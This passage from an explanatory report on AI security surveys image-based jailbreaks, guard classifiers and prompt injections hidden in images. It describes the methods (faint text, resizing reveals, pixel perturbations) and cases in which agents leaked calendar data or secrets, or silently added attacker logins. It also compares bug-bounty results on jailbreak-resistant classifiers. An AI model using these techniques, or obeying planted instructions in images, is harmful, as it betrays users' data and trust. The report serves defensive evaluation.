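|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 62.9% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

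In their abstract, Azulay and colleagues report a success rate on Claude of 40.9% for the visual cipher and 10.7% for the typed one, by far the largest gap in the table after five tries. On four of the other models, the two versions differ by 2.5 percentage points or less. The gap on Claude is evidence that its refusals cover typed ciphers better than visual ones. For Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models, the cipher itself is the bigger problem, because they answered most of the requests even when the cipher was typed.

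The other three methods gave mixed results. Across all four methods and every model with a typed counterpart, the visual version did better in 11 of 23 comparisons after five tries. Visual riddles did worse than typed riddles every time. Two methods that replaced part of a picture worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro about 46% and 49% of the time, compared with 19% for their typed counterpart, although the same model showed almost no gap on the cipher. In these comparisons, the typed version didn't always carry the same information as the picture, so the use of a picture may not fully explain the difference.

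Three language models scored each answer, and when there was no majority, the lowest score counted. All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations, and only 24 of the disagreements were between a refusal and full compliance. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models under attack, but the majority vote should limit any favour they showed themselves.

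Visual attacks can also fail because the model misunderstands the image. Models misunderstood visual riddles more often than typed ones, and Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures. A model could then become less safe without any change to its refusal training. Attack success rates alone would not show this risk until the model had improved enough to answer, so developers should count misunderstandings and refusals separately.

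### Training models on forbidden pictures

The obvious remedy is to include images in safety training. Derner and Batistič recommend fine-tuning models to refuse unsafe requests whatever form they take. Azulay and colleagues recommend adding visual jailbreaks to the examples that human raters score. Neither team trained a model this way, so their results are better evidence that safety training on text fails to cover images than that adding images would fix the problem.

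A useful test would train two copies of a model, one with images of forbidden text in its safety data and one without, and compare them on image formats and languages left out of the training. The new formats matter because Qwen3-VL-32B performed unevenly on two kinds of text in images. The test should also include images of harmless text, such as road signs, homework and invoices, because a model could refuse every forbidden request simply by rejecting all images that contain writing.

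### Reading the words out first

Derner and Batistič also propose using OCR to extract the words from pictures and passing them to an ordinary guard classifier, but again they did not measure the effect. This method suits the simple pictures in their test, and a company can add it without retraining the model.

Using OCR to read the text in an image and a classifier to check it is limited by the accuracy of both. If OCR recovers the request from 95% of pictures and the classifier catches 80% of typed requests, the pair will catch about 76% of the pictured ones. They will catch fewer in languages that the classifier handles badly. OCR also won't recover a forbidden request from a visual cipher or a scene that only implies a harmful object, because neither contains the request in ordinary letters.

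The filter should get a transcript of the text in the picture, and the model should still get the picture itself. In the Cisco study, GPT-4o answered far more of the prompts when they were typed than when they were shown as clear pictures, so replacing each picture with its text could have made GPT-4o less safe on those prompts.

### Guard models that take pictures

A multimodal guard classifier takes the picture itself as input, so it needs no transcript. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) built one such classifier, *Protect*, at FutureAGI, a company that sells AI tools. They started with Gemma 3n, a small open model from Google that accepts text, pictures and sound, and trained a separate add-on for each of four risks: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection.

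The training raised the model's F1 score for catching violations from 85.0 to 89.3 for toxic pictures, from 83.1 to 86.8 for sexist ones, and from 56.6 to 74.4 for pictures that expose private information. The model took a median of 107 milliseconds to classify a picture and 65 to classify text, which is fast enough for a live assistant.

The number of harmless pictures the guard would block can be calculated from its F1 scores and the test set's size. If *E* is the total number of errors and *C* is the number of correct verdicts in one class, then F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *E*). With F1 scores of 89.3 for toxic pictures and 76.8 for harmless ones, the guard got about 4.16*E* toxic and 1.66*E* harmless pictures right. Since the test had 990 pictures, 4.16*E* + 1.66*E* + *E* = 990, and *E* is about 145. The guard therefore missed roughly 62 of 667 toxic pictures (9%) and flagged roughly 83 of 323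 harmless ones (26%). The untrained model would have missed about 15% of the toxic pictures and flagged about 31% of the harmless ones.

A guard that blocks a quarter of harmless pictures would be hard to use in front of a general assistant. The harmless test pictures may be harder to classify than most user uploads, since many public collections of this sort contain memes, and Avinash and colleagues say the guard sometimes misreads satire.

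Protect also doesn't directly address requests written in images. Its toxicity data trains it to recognise offensive or violent pictures, which wouldn't include an image of a printed question about forging documents. Its prompt-injection data contains no pictures. Avinash and colleagues also left out examples that pair a picture with separate text, so they didn't test cases where a picture and a question each look harmless but are dangerous together.

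The Protect paper compares Protect with other guards on text alone, and gives the lack of multimodal guards as the reason. But one of those guards was Llama Guard 4, which the paper describes as able to take several images. A comparison on images was therefore possible, and without it a buyer can't tell whether Protect handles images better than the alternatives.

Larger companies use multimodal guards too. OpenAI uses a safety model to check the text and pictures that users send to its image generator and the pictures the generator produces, but this check doesn't cover answers in chat.

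### Checking the answer

A guard can also check the model's answer instead of the image. Azulay and colleagues ran the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the answers that complied and rarely flagged refusals. This is more direct evidence that output checks work on requests in images than the earlier SafeRI result, which came from typed prompts.

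Refusals are easy for the guard to let through, however, so the researchers would need to run it on ordinary helpful answers to find out how often it blocks them. An attacker could also try to get the answer in a form that the guard doesn't recognise. Still, the guard is the only remedy that any of these teams tested against forbidden requests in pictures, and it needed no change to the model.

### Whether the gap is closing

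OpenAI regularly tests how its models handle forbidden requests that combine text and images. The evaluation in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures the share of responses that are safe. OpenAI reports that Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used the same kind of evaluation for GPT-5.5.

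These results suggest that OpenAI's newer model is safer with pictures, but not that the gap between text and images has narrowed. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses typed jailbreaks much more reliably than its predecessor, so the gap may be unchanged. Measuring it would require sending the same requests as text and as images, but OpenAI's image evaluation uses requests that combine the two. OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores from different system cards, because the tests and graders change.

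Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives separate results for harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations, but not for those in images, although its capabilities chapter includes four multimodal tests. A newer model isn't always safer, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

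Outside tests have had mixed results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all the models it covered became much less safe under deliberate attack, both with text alone and with text and images. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 resisted both the old FigStep pictures and the new visual cipher, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered over 40% of the requests in each after five tries. On the models that Derner and Batistič tested in June 2025, the safety gap between typed text and text in images was already small or reversed for plain English in a clear picture. None of these studies repeated the Slovenian test on newer models, though that test would show a real improvement most clearly.

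## Images that a person, a filter and a model read differently

The user was the attacker in the tests above, but in an indirect prompt injection an honest user passes on a picture without knowing that someone else has planted an instruction in it. Suppose the supplier sends our clerk an invoice image with a hidden instruction to the assistant. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice and the company's filter finds no suspicious text, but the model reads the instruction and may follow it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks like this on medical images, AI browsers and coding tools. The medical studies measured how often the attack worked, while most of the evidence on commercial products comes from individual demonstrations.

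### Three kinds of mismatch

The simplest method is faint text, written in nearly the same colour as its background. A digital image stores each pixel's colour as numbers, so a program can detect differences that a person may not see. A vision-language model's image encoder works from those numbers, and its output sometimes preserves enough of the letters for the model to read them. An attacker can test whether a model reads faint text without knowing how the model works.

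Other writing appears only when the image is shrunk, which many products do to large images before passing them to the model. Each pixel in the small image is calculated from one or more pixels in the large one, some of which count more than others. The simplest resizing method keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. Reducing an image to a quarter of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in 16, so about 94% of the original pixels have no effect on what the model receives. An image can therefore look harmless at full size but contain legible writing when it is smaller. An attacker has to know how the product resizes images to exploit this, but doesn't need access to the model.

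A third method uses no writing. The attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, chosen so that their effects on the model add up. Suppose a picture has 150,000 colour values, and increasing any one of them by one unit would raise or lower a model's score by 0.001. If the attacker changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 1.5. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move it by only about 0.004. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why the attacker usually needs the model's weights, or those of a similar model, to calculate the right directions.

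| | What a person sees | What OCR can find | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint writing | Little or nothing unusual | The writing, if the OCR is sensitive enough | Very little |
| Writing revealed by resizing | An ordinary picture | The writing, but only in the resized image | How the product resizes images |
| Pixel changes without writing | An ordinary picture | Nothing | Usually the weights of this model or a similar one |

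### Hidden instructions in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Nature Communications*, gives the clearest measure of the harm in a specialised task. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, skin photography, endoscopy and stained tissue. They asked four models from 2024 to describe the images, and added an instruction to report that the organ was healthy. They typed the instruction, wrote it in the picture, or wrote it in another picture that the model received first. The text in the pictures was plain, faint or tiny. The team repeated each test three times, making 594 attacks in total, and a physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

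The table combines the results for typed instructions and instructions in pictures. The attack success rate, the study's own measure, is the increase in the share of cancers missed. The last column divides that increase by the share of cancers the model found without an attack.

| Model | Missed without attack | Missed with attack | Attack success rate | Share of otherwise detected cancers lost |
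|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The attack's published success rate against Claude 3 Opus is two percentage points lower than the figure calculated from the rounded miss rates. GPT-4o and Reka Core both lost about 86% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. Reka Core looks less vulnerable on the study's measure because it already missed so many cancers that the attack had fewer left to hide.

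Faint writing worked about as well as plain writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but not on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% of cancers with plain writing and 33% with faint writing, still well above its rate without an attack. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% to 14%, lower than without an attack, so it probably couldn't read the faint text. An attacker who makes the writing too faint for people to notice therefore risks making it unreadable to the model too.

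Clusmann and colleagues also tested three defences: reminding the model to follow high ethical standards, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and check the first answer, and combining the two. None of these helped on three of the models. The second copy received the same picture, so the same instruction could mislead it. With the ethical reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported no disease in 15 of 54 attacked cases, down from 35. It would have missed the disease in about nine without the attack, so the reminder removed most of the attack's effect.

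The researchers had to leave out a fifth model, Gemini 1.5, because it refused to interpret radiology images. That guardrail also prevented the attack, which depended on the model interpreting the images.

The study used only 18 different images, so its 594 attacks are far from independent. It also simulated the attack, and no doctor relied on the answers. A real attacker would have to alter an image before the hospital sent it to the model, for example at an outside clinic or through a malicious browser extension.

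Some of the same researchers later tested newer models on 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*). Misleading text that stayed on screen for the whole clip reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

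The researchers then compared obvious text with two less conspicuous versions on ten clips that showed bleeding. One version resembled the device information on a surgical display, and the other was small. The table gives the share of clips in which each model correctly reported bleeding.

| Model | No attack | Obvious text | Imitation device information | Small text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
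| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

Inconspicuous text usually did less damage than obvious text, as it had on the Claude models in the cancer study. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it still caused clinically relevant losses on every model. The evidence for this is strong for o4-mini-high and Qwen but weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell only from 100% to 93%.

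The text in this bleeding test was a false statement that there was no bleeding. Like the paper label that made CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod, it contained no instructions. When the researchers asked the models to assess details such as flow and quantity before answering, the text made those assessments less accurate too. The models seem to have used the text as evidence about the scene.

### Screenshots and resized pictures

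An AI agent that reads a hidden instruction in an image can act on it immediately. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published in October 2025 by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, describes an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib put text on a page in a form almost invisible to people. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant treated the text as commands and could carry them out with its browser tools, in accounts where the user was already signed in.

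Comet's source code is closed, so Chaikin and Sahib of Brave couldn't confirm how the assistant read the text. They suspect that OCR extracted it and that Comet passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. If they are right, the OCR software could read text that people couldn't, and a filter placed after the OCR step might have caught the instruction.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published the details on October 21. The post gives no success rate and no response from Perplexity. Brave is also a competitor that is working on its own browsing agent, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*. The post's other example, an attack on the Fellou browser, used visible text on a web page, so it is evidence of prompt injection but not of a mismatch between what people and models read.

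The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the resizing attack in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the command-line tool Gemini CLI, as well as on Genspark, another company's product. In the Gemini CLI test, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. The resized picture contained an instruction, and the assistant followed it by sending the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address.

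The command-line tool showed no preview of the picture. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size original, so a careful user would have inspected the wrong image. Before the attack would work, Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing method from outside, using test images, because software libraries implement even the same method differently. It then released free software that generates such pictures, which lets other researchers check the finding but also saves attackers some work. Trail of Bits gave no success rates.

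Google doesn't regard the finding as a vulnerability in the tool's default configuration because the user must first override the default safety settings, according to AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a press report. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of the Zapier connector, which links the assistant to services such as a calendar and approves every action without asking the user. Both statements could be true, because the connector's default settings may override the Gemini CLI's. Google's answer also addresses only the data theft. Asking the user before each action could have stopped the email, but the model would still have received a picture that the user never saw.

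### Images in code repositories

Coding agents read whole repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's files, and outsiders can often propose additions to these folders. DeepKeep (2026) announced an attack called InkJect in a press release on July 1. The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public repository, and the model reads it when a developer asks for a feature based on that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page for a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use, without mentioning it.

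DeepKeep names four models as susceptible: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. It says success rates varied between them but doesn't give the rates in its release. It also says it disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't report a response from either. DeepKeep, which sells an "AI Firewall" and other security products, claims that existing security architecture has no way to detect the attack, but the evidence in the release is too weak to support that claim. It also says that little more than a single academic paper has dealt with this kind of attack, but the cancer study had measured such an attack more than a year earlier and cites previous work on the subject.

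Later in July, Russian and English news sites described a similar attack and added that the outcome depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Ferra.ru's *Исследователи спрятали вредоносные инструкции для ИИ в обычной картинке* names no researchers, but its details match Ghostcommit, a demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group, rather than InkJect. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes the finding about tools to that group. Antipov's *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (2026) covered Ghostcommit on the same day, July 13.

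In the Ghostcommit attack, the attacker proposes adding an image containing written instructions to a project, along with a file that tells coding agents to rely on the image. When a developer later asks an agent for something routine, the agent follows the instructions, reads secrets such as passwords and writes them into the code in disguised form. The writing doesn't need to be faint, because a human reviewer may check the code without opening the image. Many automated review tools also ignore images, according to Ferra.ru.

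Plain text can cause the same problem. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how GitHub shows people a formatted page while most agents receive the raw text, including passages the page doesn't display.

ASSET's researchers tried the attack with the same model, Claude Sonnet, in three coding tools. In Cursor and Antigravity, the model read the image and put the secrets into the code. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same instructions but refused, with a reply that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested. Malwarebytes attributes the difference to the tool, which decides which files to load, which project rules to trust and what guardrails to apply.

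Using one model in several tools is a good way to isolate the effect of the tool, but Malwarebytes doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how consistent the difference was. In Claude Code, the model received the instruction and declined to follow it, perhaps because of the tool's system prompt, so the protection was still a model-layer guardrail rather than ordinary software.

This makes DeepKeep's list of models harder to interpret. The press release doesn't name the coding tool DeepKeep used, and the same models might have refused in a different one.

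### Pixel changes on an open model

Researchers at Florida International University (FIU) developed JaiLIP, a method for changing an image's pixels so that a model answers requests it would normally refuse. In the university news service article *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) reports that altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests on BLIP-2. In one example, a slightly altered picture of a traffic light led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

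The article doesn't give the original rate of harmful responses, so a doubling could mean an increase from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The second would matter far more to a company using the model. The traffic-light example is also a jailbreak, because the user wants the forbidden answer. A third party could give an honest user an altered picture, but weakening the model's refusals would barely help that attacker unless someone also asked for something harmful.

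BLIP-2 is an open model from 2023. Anyone can download it and calculate how each pixel affects its answers, which isn't possible with the closed models behind the main commercial assistants. An attacker can instead calculate the changes on an open model and hope they also work on a closed one. In the earlier example, the right changes raised the score by 1.5. If only 60% of them moved the closed model's score in the intended direction and the other 40% moved it the opposite way, the score would rise by just 0.3. With an even split, it wouldn't rise at all.

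Zimmerman reports no test on a closed model. The Cisco study described earlier gives some evidence that pixel changes can transfer to closed models. Its researchers calculated the changes using embedding models, then tried the pictures on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those pictures contained written requests, and the changes mainly made the writing easier to read, which is a different task from weakening a model's refusals with a picture that contains no text. Both closed models have also since been superseded.

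The FIU result is therefore good reason for concern about BLIP-2, and perhaps about other open models that a small business might run itself, but it is weak evidence about current closed models. To test a closed model, researchers would need to send it JaiLIP images, their unaltered originals and randomly altered copies, all with the same questions.

### Screening the picture that the model receives

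A filter can miss an instruction because it runs at the wrong point. If the company scans the clerk's invoice before resizing it, the filter and the model receive different pictures. The product should finish any resizing, cropping or conversion first, then send the same file to both. A guard model may also shrink the picture to fit its own input size, which could remove the writing or reveal different writing, so the company has to check the shrunken picture too.

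Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling and limiting the dimensions of uploads. This removes the resizing mismatch, but the product would reject some large photographs, and the clerk would have to shrink them before uploading. Shrinking them could make the hidden writing appear, but the clerk would have a chance to see it before sending the file.

If a product has to resize images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the exact image the model will receive, even in command-line tools. Our clerk might then notice a line of text that wasn't on the original invoice. A preview can't help with writing too faint to see or with pixel changes that contain no writing. It also works only if someone looks at it, and a developer won't inspect every image an agent opens in a repository.

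OCR can screen large numbers of images without a person, and it should detect the resizing attack if it runs on the resized file. A product could also compare the text in the original with the text in the smaller version. Ordinary images usually lose legible text when they shrink, so text that appears only in the smaller version would be a strong sign of an attack.

An OCR filter is less dependable when the model can read text that the OCR software can't. DeepKeep reports that skewing text or distorting its perspective defeated OCR-based scanning, while the models still read the text accurately. This is plausible, because a vision-language model can use context to work out distorted words. But DeepKeep sells an alternative to OCR-based scanning, and in its release it doesn't name the OCR software or report how many images the software missed. A buyer could test the claim by distorting the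 same text by different amounts and recording what the OCR software and the model each read.

A classifier may fail to flag even a perfect transcript. A sentence reporting a healthy organ is harmless in most medical records, and a project rule about how to format code looks like thousands of others. A stricter filter could block our clerk's real invoices, which are full of instructions, such as to pay within 30 days or use a new bank account. The filter would need to determine whom each instruction addresses and whether the clerk asked the assistant to act on it. Transcription doesn't help with pixel changes, which contain no writing.

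The remaining defence is to treat any text in an image as data. If a product uses OCR, it can mark the extracted words as outside content before the model reads them, which Comet apparently failed to do. Marking is harder when the model reads the picture directly, because there are no extracted words to mark. The developer can instruct or train the model not to obey writing in pictures, but the model still has to apply that rule correctly each time. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting the agent's actions so that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive one without the user's explicit approval.

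These measures target instructions, so they might not have helped in the surgical test, where the caption contained none. A model that treated the caption as data could still have accepted it as true. The model would also have had to detect that the caption contradicted the video, as Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally did when it flagged that the on-screen text didn't match the scene.

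## Test scores, adaptive attackers and the cost of stricter screening

A detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks can overstate protection. A guard that blocks 95 of 100 listed attacks has a 95% detection rate, but an attacker who finds one of the five it misses can use that attack every time.

Published sets of jailbreaks also become less reliable as tests over time, because developers can train on them. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the set, which is one explanation for Qwen3Guard's much lower accuracy on Young's new prompts. Old attacks remain useful for checking that a repair still holds. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds for this reason, and added new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. This is good evidence that Astra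 resists those attacks better than its predecessor, but it doesn't show how often Astra would refuse someone who had spent a week looking for a way past it.

### Three cloud platforms on a fixed list

Unit 42's comparison of cloud guardrails used a fixed set of prompts. Unit 42 took the 123 malicious prompts, each a single text message, from JailbreakBench, choosing ones that people had judged successful in earlier tests. The 1,000 harmless prompts covered photography, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code, and included some innocent questions with words such as "kill" and "drugs". All three platforms ran the same language model, so differences in their results should come from the filters.

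| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Malicious prompts the input filter blocked | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Malicious prompts the model refused, with input filters off | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Harmful answers the output filter then caught | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful answers that reached the user | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The model's own refusals stopped 89% of the malicious prompts, nearly as many as the two better input filters. Unit 42 doesn't count how many harmless prompts the model refused, so we can't tell whether it refused fewer of them than the filters blocked.

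The output filters did better here than in the run described earlier. With the input filters off, the model produced 14 harmful answers on each platform, and the output filters caught between 57% and 93% of them. Fourteen answers are too few to rank the filters with any confidence.

Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. The only harmless prompts that the other two input filters blocked were requests to review code. The false positive rate therefore depends on what users ask, and Platform 3 would be much more annoying for a tutoring company than for a travel agent. A company using milder settings than Unit 42's would probably block fewer harmless prompts and miss more harmful ones.

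Unit 42 classified 71 input-filter misses, and 59 of them involved role play, in which the user presents the request as part of an invented scene. Its figures for Platform 1 don't quite agree, because 65 blocks out of 123 leave 58 misses, but the classification lists 51.

With the input filters on, the model gave harmful answers to five of the prompts that Platform 1 had missed, and to none that Platforms 2 and 3 had missed. This doesn't show that Platforms 2 and 3 would do as well against an attacker who adapts, because nobody wrote the prompts with these platforms in mind or reworded one after a refusal. Unit 42 had chosen prompts that once worked, but the model refused most of them, which suggests that published attacks can stop working quickly.

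Test results can be very different when the attacker adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Anthropic's bug bounty

The best contrary evidence comes from Anthropic, which paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trained them. The developers first write a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and prohibited kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes prompts and answers of each kind. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known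 jailbreak techniques, and has a model invent further attacks. It also includes ordinary harmless text in the training data.

Anthropic fine-tunes two classifiers on this material. One screens the prompt, and the other estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, generation stops.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively participated. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. The test was adaptive because Anthropic described the system to participants, told them which of their answers had passed and usually let them try again. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence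 interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. Nine contained answers to more than six at that level. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. Many of the better attempts scored well by producing long answers or by softening the question until it was nearly harmless, so Sharma and colleagues think the scores overstate how useful those answers were.

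This version also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it impractical. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers on more examples of permitted content and set new thresholds. In an automated test on chemical weapons questions, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. The test included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

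The thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38% figure therefore describe different systems. People attacked the strict version, while the usable one, which covered only chemical weapons, faced an automated test with a prepared set of attacks. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. Anthropic acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

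### The 2026 version

Further attacks on the first generation exposed two weaknesses. An attacker could split a prohibited request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) addresses both with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

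An attacker who uses these methods to get past the classifier may receive a worse answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions with two of these methods. Because the drop differed so much between the two, attackers may find another method that reduces accuracy less.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the first generation. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the protected model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

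z = 0.55 × (probe's raw score) + 0.45 × (classifier's raw score)

so a worrying 2.0 from the probe and a reassuring −1.0 from the classifier give 0.65. The pair works better than two ordinary classifiers because the mistakes overlap less, which supports the earlier point about layers.

The table compares the versions. A serious bypass is a method that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

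| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two ordinary classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the programme found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic says the screening adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

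The newer system uses much less computation, but it is less certain that it protects better. It was bypassed once in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate of 13 bypasses in 695,000 attempts, we would expect 3.7, but if bypasses occur at random, we would still see one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the version that used two ordinary classifiers, we would expect 1.7, so a single bypass is unremarkable. The conditions also changed between campaigns, as Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the reward and gave attackers the marking criteria.

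Anthropic also describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original 0.38%. It is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own copy of the first generation.

A bounty shows only how well a system resists the people who take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak against the version with two ordinary classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

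All the questions concerned weapons, so we can infer little from the results about whether a similar filter would protect customer records or detect instructions planted in an invoice. Some participants in the first programme put text in images, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate result for those attempts. The 2026 paper doesn't mention image inputs, so neither study provides a measure of protection against them.

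### Ten minutes and seven hours

Some testers measure how long a skilled person needs to find a bypass. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. A novice would probably need much longer.

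The ten minutes were spent on an attack that was already public, and the seven hours on inventing a new one. The later system is a real improvement, but only the first person to find the jailbreak has to spend seven hours. If that person publishes it and the developer doesn't fix the weakness, the next attacker may again need only ten minutes.

Two systems can't establish a trend for the whole industry, and other comparisons vary widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the Institute's work, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Times also differed between developers, with some current models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The Institute attributes such differences mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, since capability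 explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success in one of the Institute's competitions.

The Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but they still consider the delay worthwhile because it gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This argument is stronger for biological weapons, where the attacker is usually a user who must get many detailed answers, than for attacks that need only one success, such as the earlier example of a stolen customer database.

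The time needed to find a jailbreak may also fall as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The safeguards chapter of the institute's earlier report doesn't cover image inputs, so the 40-fold improvement may not apply to requests in pictures.

### Rates that state the number of tries

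For indirect prompt injection, a few published figures show what happens when an attacker tries again. Most come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and some of those tests use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives early figures. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results for Opus 5 and its competitors.

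| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
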